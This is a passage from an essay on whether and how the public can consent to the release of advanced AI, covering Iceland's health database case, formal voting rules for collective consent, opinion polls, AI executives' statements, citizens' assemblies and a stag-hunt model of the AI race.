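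It may also be unclear who can give permission for a group. *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies* reports interviews with experts in Tanzania, Bangladesh and Germany about experiments that test health policies on whole populations. The Tanzanian experts argued most strongly for asking each individual. A doctor in Bangladesh doubted that anyone chosen to vote for a community would represent it. Many of the Germans thought a referendum was unnecessary because voters had already elected representatives. An AI developer seeking one answer from all three countries would first have to settle who was entitled to give it.

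### Iceland's health database

In December 1998, Iceland's parliament passed a law that let the government license a private company to build a database from the whole nation's medical records. deCODE genetics, which had lobbied for the law, received an exclusive twelve-year licence in 2000. The law did not require patients' consent. Their records would go into the database unless they opted out, and about 20,000 people, roughly 7% of the population, did so.

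Iceland's database law had a good claim to public support. Parliament passed it by 37 votes to 20 after months of public argument, and deCODE's leaders described the outcome as a kind of community consent. Icelanders had arguably discussed the database far more than most patients discuss a consent form.

The Icelandic Medical Association opposed the law. Patients had confided in their doctors to get treatment, and critics objected to giving these records to a company without asking the patients. They also objected that people who opted out late could not remove information already in the database, and that dead people's records would be included unless they had opted out while alive.

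Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked officials to keep her dead father's records out of the database. They refused, and she sued. In November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that she could not opt out on his behalf, but that she had her own interest in keeping the records out, because information about his inherited traits might reveal something about hers. It also found that the law failed to protect privacy as the constitution required, because Parliament had left much of the protection to officials without giving them definite enough standards. The company never built the database.

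The court objected to how parliament had authorised the project. It did not say that a parliament can never do so, and it might have upheld a more precise law. The ruling concerned medical privacy under one country's constitution, so it doesn't settle anything about AI. But a law that let developers release models at an "acceptable" level of risk, and left officials to decide what that meant, would have a similar weakness, because voters could not tell what their representatives had permitted.

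Unlike AI developers, Iceland could also let people refuse without stopping the project for everyone else. The majority's decision imposed less on the 20,000 people who refused, because they could keep their records out. But the opt-out didn't fully protect Guðmundsdóttir, because her father's records could still reveal information about her.

### A formal rule for collective consent

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) use the mathematics of voting to ask which options a society consents to. Each voter ranks the options and marks those she finds acceptable. A rule then combines these answers into a list of options that have society's consent. The list may include every option or none. Someone else decides later which of the permitted options to carry out.

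They consider three reasons for keeping an option off the list. One is that too few people accept it. A rule could require approval from 50% of voters, or 90% for a more serious decision. This threshold is simple, but it treats 30 scattered people with mild objections the same as a close group of 30 who all consider the option the worst possible.

Another reason is that the option comes at the expense of a minority. Dong and colleagues adapt a rule from the economist Hervé Moulin, under which a group can block a share of the options in proportion to its size. A group of objectors can block an option if none of them finds it acceptable and

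*share of all options that every objector prefers to it > 1 − (number of objectors ÷ number of voters)*

Suppose ten people vote on five policies for a new model: no release, use in hospitals only, release to vetted users, general release with a block on imitating voices, and general release without the block. Seven people find general release without the block acceptable. The other three object to it and rank it last, so they prefer four of the five policies to it, a share of 0.8. Three objectors can block a policy if that share is above 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, so they can block this one despite the majority. Two objectors couldn't, because the share would have to be above 0.8.

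If the only choices are "deploy" and "do not deploy", people who oppose deployment prefer half of the options to it. They can block deployment only if 0.5 is greater than 1 minus their share of the voters. This requires a majority, so the rule gives a minority no protection in this case.

This basic rule also has a defect. It protects minorities but sets no minimum level of support, so it can accept an option that hardly anyone likes if the objectors don't agree on enough better ones. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of the option, instead of with all the voters. Objectors can block an option if

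*number of objectors ÷ number of approvers > 1 − share of options they all prefer to it*

The second version gives minorities more power, and no option can pass without the approval of at least half the voters. In each of these cases the objectors rank the option last and everyone else approves of it:

| Options and votes | Basic rule | Approval-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five options, 3 object and 7 approve | Blocked (0.8 > 0.7) | Blocked (0.43 > 0.2) |
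| Five options, 2 object and 8 approve | Passes (0.8 is not above 0.8) | Blocked (0.25 > 0.2) |
| Two options, 4 object and 6 approve | Passes (0.5 is below 0.6) | Blocked (0.67 > 0.5) |
| Two options, 3 object and 7 approve | Passes (0.5 is below 0.7) | Passes (0.43 is below 0.5) |

So whether a minority can stop deployment in a yes-or-no vote depends on the society's voting rule. Under the approval-weighted rule, any group of more than a third of the voters can stop it.

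The remaining reason for excluding an option is that a clearly better one exists. If everyone accepts general release with the block on imitating voices, and one person in ten rejects release without it, permitting release without the block is hard to justify. Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs and keep an option only if it beats or ties with every other option, directly or through a chain of such results. When some options have everyone's approval, only those remain.

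The existing data used to test the rules included 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could flag any as unacceptable. In 50 of those cases, simple majority approval let through at least one answer that the basic minority rule would have blocked. In 52, the basic minority rule let through an answer that lacked majority approval. The two principles do conflict in practice, although none of the data came from people deciding whether to release a model.

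The model assumes that voters answer honestly. In a real decision, a voter who would accept general release but would prefer to wait might call release unacceptable and rank it last to help block it. Dong and colleagues leave open how well their rules resist this.

The paper also says that readers can substitute "approval" for "consent" throughout without misunderstanding it. "Approval" is a fair description of what the rules achieve. Two people whose objections under the basic rule fall just short of blocking the policy haven't consented to it the way a patient consents to surgery, but they have taken part in a procedure that gives weight to their objections.

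### Who writes the list

Under these rules, the outcome can depend as much on the list of options as on the votes. Suppose the developer adds a sixth option, publishing the model's weights, which the three objectors who blocked general release without the voice block like even less than that release. They now prefer only four of six options to the release, a share of about 0.67, so the basic rule no longer lets them block it. Although they can still block publication of the weights, adding it as an option was enough to save the release from their veto.

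Opponents of a release can also change the result by adding options to the list. Suppose seven of ten people want to release a model now and find any delay unacceptable, while three accept any delay but not immediate release. If the choice is between release and a one-year delay, the basic rule accepts only release. If delays of two, three and four years are added, the three can block release, because they prefer four of the five options to it. The seven can block the longer delays but not the one-year delay, because they prefer only release to it, and one option in five (0.2) is less than the 0.3 they need. The rule now counts society as consenting to a one-year delay that seven of the ten find unacceptable, although nobody has changed their mind.

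The approval-weighted rule avoids that result by accepting none of the five options. But the AI model must still be either released or withheld. Accepting no option favours developers if they may release anything that hasn't been forbidden, and favours their opponents if developers need permission first. Dong and colleagues' formal model doesn't specify which default applies, so a society would have to settle that before voting.

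A referendum on AI would have a simpler form of the same problem. If the question were "Should the government allow advanced AI?", the yes votes would combine people who want strict licensing with people who want no rules. Hansson's complaint that consent presents people with a finished proposal applies here too. A fair procedure would let members of the public propose options, and an independent body would have to remove duplicates and decoys before the vote.

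### People without a vote

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where the leading AI companies are based. If Americans voted to permit a powerful model, the result might bind the Americans who had opposed it, but it would not bind a woman in Nairobi, who faces many of the same risks and had no vote.

One remedy is to give every country a veto, just as every social unit in Mali could refuse. There are far fewer governments than people, so unanimous agreement becomes more likely, but it is still improbable. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be about 14%. A veto would also give the few thousand citizens of the smallest states as much power as more than a billion Indians. When a dictator's government agrees to a risk, it is doubtful that its people have consented in any sense.

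Deciding by worldwide majority would treat individuals more equally but could hide serious disagreements. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests breaking a global consultation down by region, since Western participants might care more about individual privacy and precaution, and people in Africa and India more about development and control over their own data. This would show decision-makers where people disagree but would not settle whose view should win. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity and independent of AI companies and national governments.

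Children are in a different position, because they will eventually be able to vote. Until then, their parents can consent to medical treatment for them, but only with the child's interests in mind, a duty parents don't have when they vote. A father may vote to allow a risky model because it will raise the value of his pension fund. Some countries could give parents an extra vote for each child, but nothing would make parents cast it for the child's sake. A better protection is to make decisions expire, so that people who were ten when a parliament first licensed a model can help decide about it at twenty.

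People who don't exist yet can't consent, so the living can at most act as trustees for them. A trustee may take risks with a child's inheritance if the child is likely to benefit, but not to enrich herself. Similarly, today's voters have a much better case for accepting a risk to later generations if those generations would share in the gains, for example from cures for inherited diseases, than if the voters would enjoy the gains themselves and leave the danger to others. Treating voters as trustees rules out some of the choices they could make at future people's expense, though it doesn't give future people a say.

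### States that refuse

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering when those refusing are primary contributors to the emissions it would address. They are replying to critics who say that solar geoengineering must not go ahead without consent from states and their citizens.

This argument has some merit. A man who has set fire to a terrace of houses can hardly forbid his neighbours to spray water on his garden. But he hasn't consented just because they override him. He has lost the right to refuse, and the neighbours still need to show that spraying is a good idea. Treating a country as one person is also unfair to citizens who produced few emissions or voted to reduce them.

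An AI company would have trouble using the argument against a country that refuses its model. Under the argument, people lose their right to refuse only if they helped cause the danger, and the countries most responsible for the dangers of advanced AI are those whose companies build it. If the argument carries over at all, it supports overriding an American or Chinese refusal to accept inspections or limits on training. A country that has built no advanced models would keep its right to refuse. The argument also wouldn't make universal consent to geoengineering easy, because many countries have emitted little and could still refuse.

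### What polls measure

Polls are the quickest way to find out what a whole population thinks of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter of adults thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

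This is good evidence of public unease, but it is not a refusal of consent. The people who said "too quickly" may want anything from an extra month of testing to a permanent ban. Nobody asked them about a particular model, or told them what its safeguards were or what would follow from each answer. Opinions given in a few seconds may also change once people hear the arguments.

If 64% had said they were happy with the pace, that would not have been consent either, because stating an opinion doesn't give permission. Respondents also have no authority to answer for people who weren't polled. Even a perfectly accurate poll only predicts how people would answer if someone entitled to ask for their permission did so, which makes it a form of hypothetical consent.

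A Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites found that 57% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community. A local council with the power to refuse planning permission can turn that opposition into a decision the company has to obey. But the council can refuse only the building, so the company can still train the same model in a data centre somewhere else.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban was to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". This is a sensible default, since developers would have to wait for public support. But the statement did not define buy-in. If 60% approval in one American poll were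 enough, a good advertising campaign might achieve it, and the woman in Nairobi would again have no say. The condition would mean more if it specified which body had to vote and which countries' people that body had to represent.

Elections produce binding decisions, but they register views on a single issue poorly. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. A voter in that last group has no obvious way to refuse AI at the ballot box, though she can still help choose a legislature entitled to make laws about it.

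### "No one voted for this"

Critics of the AI companies often complain both that nobody asked the public and that the public would have said no. The philosopher Émile Torres makes both complaints in Truthdig. Torres recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governing board, and points out that the company never did. Torres also thinks the public would probably end the project if given a vote.

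Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build AI that can replace human labour. Companies skip that question and ask people how they would adjust the product. In his example, Anthropic and a nonprofit asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles for Claude, Anthropic's model. Since the company decided what to do with the answers, he regards such exercises as little more than market research.

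The first complaint is stronger than the second. Polls suggest that most Americans want AI to slow down, but they don't show that most would vote to stop it, and more than a billion people use it. Lovely and Torres don't need to predict how people would vote, because a developer that exposes people to serious risks without any public authorisation does something questionable even if those people would have agreed.

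Amodei accepts part of the criticism. In an interview broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked him who had elected him and Altman, and he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making these decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. A year later, in the post that Castro reported, he wrote that efficiency and security are never good enough reasons to give up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared handing government to AI with accepting an autocrat because autocrats decide faster.

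Amodei argues that elected governments should make the rules for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slowing down would give people time to deliberate. He wanted democratic governments to help companies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how far AI could take over the development of its own successors, and control the pace of the most advanced work.

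Defenders of the companies can add that a free society doesn't usually vote on new products, and that there was no referendum on the telephone. Parliaments can ban a dangerous product, and if they know about AI and haven't banned it, they have arguably allowed it. This defence is reasonable for an ordinary business, but weaker for companies whose own leaders warn that their product might cause a catastrophe, because people usually expect a government to license such things in advance, as it does nuclear power stations. A legislature may also have failed to act only because its members are divided or slow. When the interview with Cooper was broadcast, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test their models for safety.

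Lovely quotes Amodei saying on a podcast in February 2026 that representative governments might one day help to write Claude's principles, but that "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." In September Amodei told CBS that some combination of elected governments might oversee the technology through "joint governance", though this would take years. Lovely replies that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive within about a year, so the public might get its say only after the most important decisions have been made. This is a serious problem for Amodei's position. Proposing a law in November partly addressed it, but the law would have to pass before the models it was meant to control were in use.

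In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A rule that slows everyone can protect the leader, so even if the rule is a good one, there is good reason for someone other than the leader to write it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the public may decide to stop AI development. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first and everyone would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The critics want the public to be able to choose to stop whether or not Anthropic believes this.

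Like any citizen, Amodei is entitled to argue against a ban, and voters should hear his point about other countries before they decide. His opinion doesn't prevent a legislature from considering a ban. But the longer companies keep building while lawmakers debate, the harder it becomes to stop, so in practice the companies can eliminate the option of a ban without winning the argument. A parliament could prevent this by debating a ban now, while it has the power to enforce one. If it then voted the ban down and passed a licensing law, developers could truthfully say that one country's representatives had been free to refuse and had given them permission.

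## What citizens' assemblies can and cannot authorise

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Some governments use assemblies to get a better-informed answer than they would from a poll. For example, a parliament would learn little from a poll on whether the public would accept a licensing law for AI, because most respondents would never have heard the arguments on either side.

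Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically send thousands of invitations at random. They then select members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Over several weekends the members question experts and campaigners, then discuss the evidence in small groups, where a facilitator keeps confident speakers from dominating. At the end they vote on recommendations. Almost 600 assemblies had taken place by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to urban planning, according to an OECD count cited by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them.

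Supporters claim that an assembly shows what the whole public would accept if everyone had the members' time and information. This is a claim about hypothetical consent, but it is better supported than most such claims because real people have gone through the process and could have said no.

### Deliberations about biobanks

Before UK Biobank opened, it consulted the public on matters such as its consent procedure. Critics complained that the public couldn't question the project's basic assumptions or set the agenda, according to *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*. Organisers of some later biobank events gave participants more freedom.

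In British Columbia, a research team led by the bioethicist Michael Burgess held one of these events in the spring of 2007. The team thought existing biobank policy suffered from "democratic deficits", according to *Engaging the Public on Biobanks*. The researchers invited residents at random and, from those willing to take part, chose a group of 25 that would represent the province. Participants received a workbook and an information session, then talked in small groups and all together. When they couldn't agree, the organisers recorded the main opinions and the reasons for the disagreement, according to *Genuine participation in participant-centred research initiatives*.

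The group designed an imaginary biobank for the province over two weekends. Participants did not always stay close to the evidence, and one argued in a small group that doctors looking for a polio vaccine had created HIV. Random selection, like an election, brings in people with mistaken beliefs, but an assembly can at least give them someone to question.

Most participants supported biobanks in principle and agreed that biobanks needed adequate governance. *Community Engagement for Big Epidemiology* reports that 25 people in Tasmania, who deliberated over two weekends, also strongly supported a proposed biobank and made specific proposals on consent, privacy, governance, funding and sharing any commercial benefits. Both groups therefore cared about how a biobank would be run as well as whether it should exist, which fits the view that broad consent is consent to governance.

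The 2007 event had only a modest effect on policy. A provincial biobanking organisation, the BC BioLibrary, followed it with another in 2009. According to *Case 10*, a case study from CIHR, Canada's health research funder, the 2009 participants discussed five topics, including consent and governance, chosen to meet the BioLibrary's needs. In *Evolutionary concepts in biobanking*, the BioLibrary credits the two events with strengthening its dealings with its ethics board, physicians and researchers, because "the public's wishes are in line with the vision of the BC BioLibrary". The endorsement helped the BioLibrary, but these accounts don't show whether it would have changed its plans if the participants had disagreed.

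The participants in British Columbia didn't have to consent for anyone else, because a biobank built to their design would still have had to ask each donor. An assembly that approved the release of a powerful AI model could not leave the final choice to each person.

### Drawing lots and signing up

Engaged California, a state government programme, began its first statewide consultation on 7 May 2026. Until 2 July, any resident could fill in its online questionnaire, *Impact of AI on work* (2026), which asked how AI was affecting their work, what they thought it would do to the economy and what the government should do about it. The state then planned to hold live discussions with a smaller group "reflective of the California workforce", according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Staff would choose this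 group by lottery from people who had filled in the questionnaire and expressed interest.

More than 2,700 people took part in the surveys and discussions, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. That is roughly one Californian in 14,000. The governor published the results on 13 October. The three ideas with the strongest support were holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and making rules about where and how AI can be used safely. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that one participant wanted to force companies to "open up their black box".

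A lottery among volunteers, unlike one among all residents, over-represents people who are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 10% of Californians fear losing their jobs to AI and are five times as likely as others to sign up. They will make up about 36% of the volunteers (50 out of every 140) and, on average, the same share of the assembly. Selecting members to match the workforce by age and occupation would correct this only to the extent that fear of AI correlates with age and occupation.

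Random invitations reduce self-selection but don't remove it, because people can decline. For a 2013 deliberation about biobanks in California, researchers contacted 162 people who had already said they were willing to take part in further studies, and only 53 agreed to come.

Open participation lets anyone with a grievance speak, and officials may hear about a problem that no member of a small random group has experienced. But the number of people who sign up in favour of something is weak evidence of how many others would agree.

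Forty randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county was in a good position to act on the results because they concerned its own use of AI. It could tell its staff not to use a chatbot for certain decisions, but it had no power over whether the chatbot's developer released a new version.

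Small groups can also give the wrong answer by chance. If 60% of an informed public would accept a policy, a random group of 25 has about a 15% chance of producing a majority against it, compared with less than 1% for a group of 150. Both figures assume that members decide independently, but assembly members are meant to discuss the policy with one another. One persuasive member could sway a whole assembly, so organisers would get better evidence by running several assemblies separately and comparing the results.

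### Forums run with AI companies

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have run the largest deliberations on AI products. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in their 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality. Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024.

The 2024 forum involved about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. They read background material, talked in small groups and questioned experts, then rated 19 proposals about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Participants preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembered their past behaviour, and wanted it to be open about the tasks it completed. They were more willing to let an agent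 help with a user's relationships if the other person knew about it. So they gave some weight to third parties' interests, although they were judging a product feature rather than a danger to the public.

In several countries, participants viewed AI's benefits much more favourably after the forum. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants may have learned that AI was useful, so these results don't show that the forum was biased, even though they would please a company that sells AI. The background material listed drawbacks as well as benefits.

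About 1,000 other people answered the surveys without deliberating, which helps to separate the forum's effects from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. This comparison can't show whether the discussions or the reading changed people's minds, which would require a group that only reads. *Effect of deliberation on the public's attitudes toward consent policies* reports a study with such a group, in which researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate about biobanks, receive written materials or do neither.

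Stanford CDDRL describes the forum as a model for how informed public discussion can shape AI, but gives no example of a Meta product that changed as a result. None of the 19 proposals concerned whether Meta should release agents at all.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with OpenAI in June 2023 to find out which AI risks Americans cared about most. A thousand people, chosen to match the US population, compared pairs of statements about what it would take to make AI safe, and could add their own. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, but participants wrote all of the top five. The most popular was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because it is dangerous to rely on something they don't understand. The least popular was a call to get rid of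 regulations and let AI "run wild".

This exercise was closer to a survey than to an assembly, because most participants heard no evidence and did not discuss the issues with each other. Six later attended a roundtable with OpenAI, where one worried that people would lose control of their lives if AI made better decisions than they did. The organisers found these six by contacting the first few volunteers.

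OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending the roundtable, considering the report and responding to it. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended, among other things, that companies monitor their models after release and test for excessive reliance on them, but OpenAI had not promised to do any of this.

The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." They had set this rule in advance, and it made sense for a project to design tests for language models, since no test could fulfil that participant's wish. But if OpenAI had cited the exercise as evidence of consent, the rule would have been a serious defect, because it excluded people who wanted to refuse.

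Anthropic has reached far more people by using AI to interview them. Landemore reports that in 2025 the company interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. These users could describe what they hoped to use AI for, but they probably didn't include many of the people put at risk by others' use of it, such as a grandmother who gets a phone call from a fraudster.

### Plans for a global assembly

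The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation a central part of international AI governance. Connected by Data, a nonprofit, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper and recommended ways for the United Nations to include citizens in its next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It then scheduled workshops for September, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

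So far the campaign has been building support and methods, and no government has given it a decision about AI to make. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had earlier listed several possible designs. In one, partners around the world would hold local dialogues within a common framework and combine the results in a global report. In another, an expert group would have money to commission existing assemblies to deliberate, for example by asking a standing assembly on climate change to consider AI's environmental effects.

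Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes a process in three stages. Because a full global assembly might take years, she would begin by using AI chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

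She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments that ignore it damage their reputations. She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. That reply is fair for a statement of principles, but it works less well for a decision to publish a powerful model's weights, because the people left out couldn't reverse it later.

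The companies' models would also summarise complaints about the companies. Landemore would have several models work together so that their disagreements left a record, but she accepts that a few companies would still control them. She also cites *The Economist*'s comparison of 25 models with the World Values Survey, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed.

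### The stag hunt

In a September 2026 essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, applied the idea of a global assembly to the speed of AI development. Amodei had just called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

Landemore and Tang argue that competing AI companies can't simply agree to slow down, because their governments are competing too. The American and Chinese governments each fear that the other will gain an advantage, and American companies and officials use that fear to argue against binding rules at home.

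Landemore and Tang think the AI race is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, which they take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if every hunter stays at his post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a certain but much smaller meal. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

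Some invented payoffs show how the two games differ. Each number is what a developer gets, depending on what its one rival does:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 2 | 1 |

If the developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The developer should therefore slow down if *p* is above one half. If racing ahead alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would then be worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*, so the developer should race even if it is certain that its rival will slow down.

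Landemore and Tang's argument depends on their view that a lead in AI is worth less than a shared slowdown, because racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks powerful AI is fairly safe, and that the first country to build it will dominate the others, would keep racing no matter how much its rival reassured it.

Trust is also harder to maintain in a larger group. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, and a single defection is enough to spoil the slowdown. The chance that all five slow down is about 59%, which is just enough to justify slowing down with the payoffs in the table. If each rival's chance falls to 85%, the chance that all five slow down is only 44%, and racing is the better choice for the developer.

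Landemore and Tang think rival AI companies and governments need verification and a witness that they all find credible. Evaluators working inside AI companies could help with verification. But if the companies bring in the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, a rival company has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

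A global citizens' assembly would have no obvious commercial or national interest in the outcome, an advantage over existing arrangements. But its members couldn't inspect a data centre, so they would depend on technical evaluators. Governments might also doubt its credibility. If 1,000 members were drawn in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. American officials might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, while Chinese officials might distrust experts who came mostly from American companies and universities.

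The stag hunt argument in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's title. To end a stag hunt, the assembly only needs people to believe it when it reports that everyone is keeping their promises. To decide how much risk humanity should accept, it also needs the standing to decide for people who never chose its members.

### Lafont's objection

An opinion piece in the Miami Herald argues that well-designed deliberation produces priorities that have "democratic legitimacy behind them". In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that an assembly cannot provide this legitimacy by itself, because giving it the power to decide would require everyone else to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot hold to account.

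An assembly's decision doesn't show what any particular person outside it would have decided, though supporters often answer that the members are ordinary people, so their conclusions are the ones the rest of us would have reached. Suppose an assembly of 100 votes 70 to 30 to license a new model. A woman who wasn't selected can't tell which group she would have joined unless she works through the arguments herself, because both groups include people like her who studied the same evidence.

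Lafont also points out that deliberation makes the members less like the public. Their opinions may match the public's at the start, but if the process works, some of them will change their minds while people outside the assembly will not. If the assembly's conclusion differs from what most people think, acting on it means overruling the majority.

In 2004, an assembly of 160 British Columbia residents spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, just short of the 60% required. In a second referendum in 2009, about 61% voted against it. The assembly may well have been right about what informed people would choose, but if the government had treated its vote as the public's consent, it would have introduced a system that the public later rejected.

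Defenders of assemblies can point to juries. A defendant doesn't choose the jurors and can't vote them out, yet their verdict binds him. This shows that people chosen by lot can have authority, but jurors get theirs from a legal system that defines their task, supervises the trial and allows appeals. A legislature could similarly give authority to a citizens' assembly. A company or charity could not do so merely by drawing lots.

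Lafont thinks assemblies can still improve public debate, for example by alerting voters when informed people reach a conclusion that most of the public rejects. The woman could then read the arguments of both the 70 and the 30 and decide whether to change her mind before an election or referendum.

### Who asks, who answers and who acts

An assembly's conclusions also depend on the question it is given. Meta asked how its agents should behave, and California asked about work and the economy, so neither exercise could show how high a risk of catastrophe people would accept. The organisers in British Columbia left the discussion much more open in 2007 than in 2009. Narrow questions produce recommendations that officials can use, but people can reject the whole project only when the question is open.

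One remedy is to let citizens chosen by lot set the agenda. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a standing citizens' council for this purpose since 2019. Its 24 members choose subjects for separate assemblies and follow up on the recommendations, which the regional parliament must debate. A similar council could ask whether a country should permit a certain kind of AI at all, even if no company or minister wanted to raise the question.

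Most assemblies can only advise. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*, the executive order that followed Engaged California's launch tells state agencies to use its findings "to the extent practicable". President Emmanuel Macron made a much stronger promise in 2019, when he told the 150 members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". He later rejected some of them, and others reached parliament in a weaker form. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online participation can produce engagement without real influence unless institutions commit to act.

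Still, a government shouldn't have to obey every recommendation, because assembly members can be wrong and voters can't remove them. A reasonable compromise is to require the legislature to vote on each recommendation by a fixed date and to publish its reasons for any refusal. Legislators, whom voters can remove, would then make the final decision.

### Models that change between meetings

A citizens' assembly might approve a particular model only after the developer had replaced it. Engaged California took five months to get from its first questionnaire to its report. Meta and Stanford held their 2024 forum partly because AI had changed so much since their forum a year earlier. Chatbots had given way to agents that could complete complex tasks, and models could handle images, video and audio as well as text.

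Assemblies can avoid much of this problem by making decisions that don't depend on any one model. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear for those values, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing why a model malfunctioned, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should act, but within limits an assembly helped set beforehand.

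How much risk to accept is already being discussed without the public. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Altman saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. He may be right, and an assembly could examine which bad things he means, who would suffer them and what those people would get in return. Its members could discuss this without knowing how a neural network works.

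Another answer is to keep an assembly permanently available. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several citizens' juries working in parallel on subjects such as safety and economic change, with a further jury to settle conflicts between them. Because the juries would already exist, they could reconvene quickly. A 2026 California bill, AB 2103, proposed making Engaged California permanent so that it would continue under later governors.

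Members of a standing assembly would understand the technology better with time, but they would also become less like the public, and companies would learn whom to lobby. Replacing a third of the members every few months would limit both problems, though the assembly would lose some experience. The assembly could take part in decisions to renew or suspend a model's licence, provided it received the same evidence as the regulator.

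### What each design could authorise

Ireland has shown how an assembly can lead to a decision by the whole electorate. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. The assembly informed the politicians and the campaign, but the authority to change the constitution came from the referendum.

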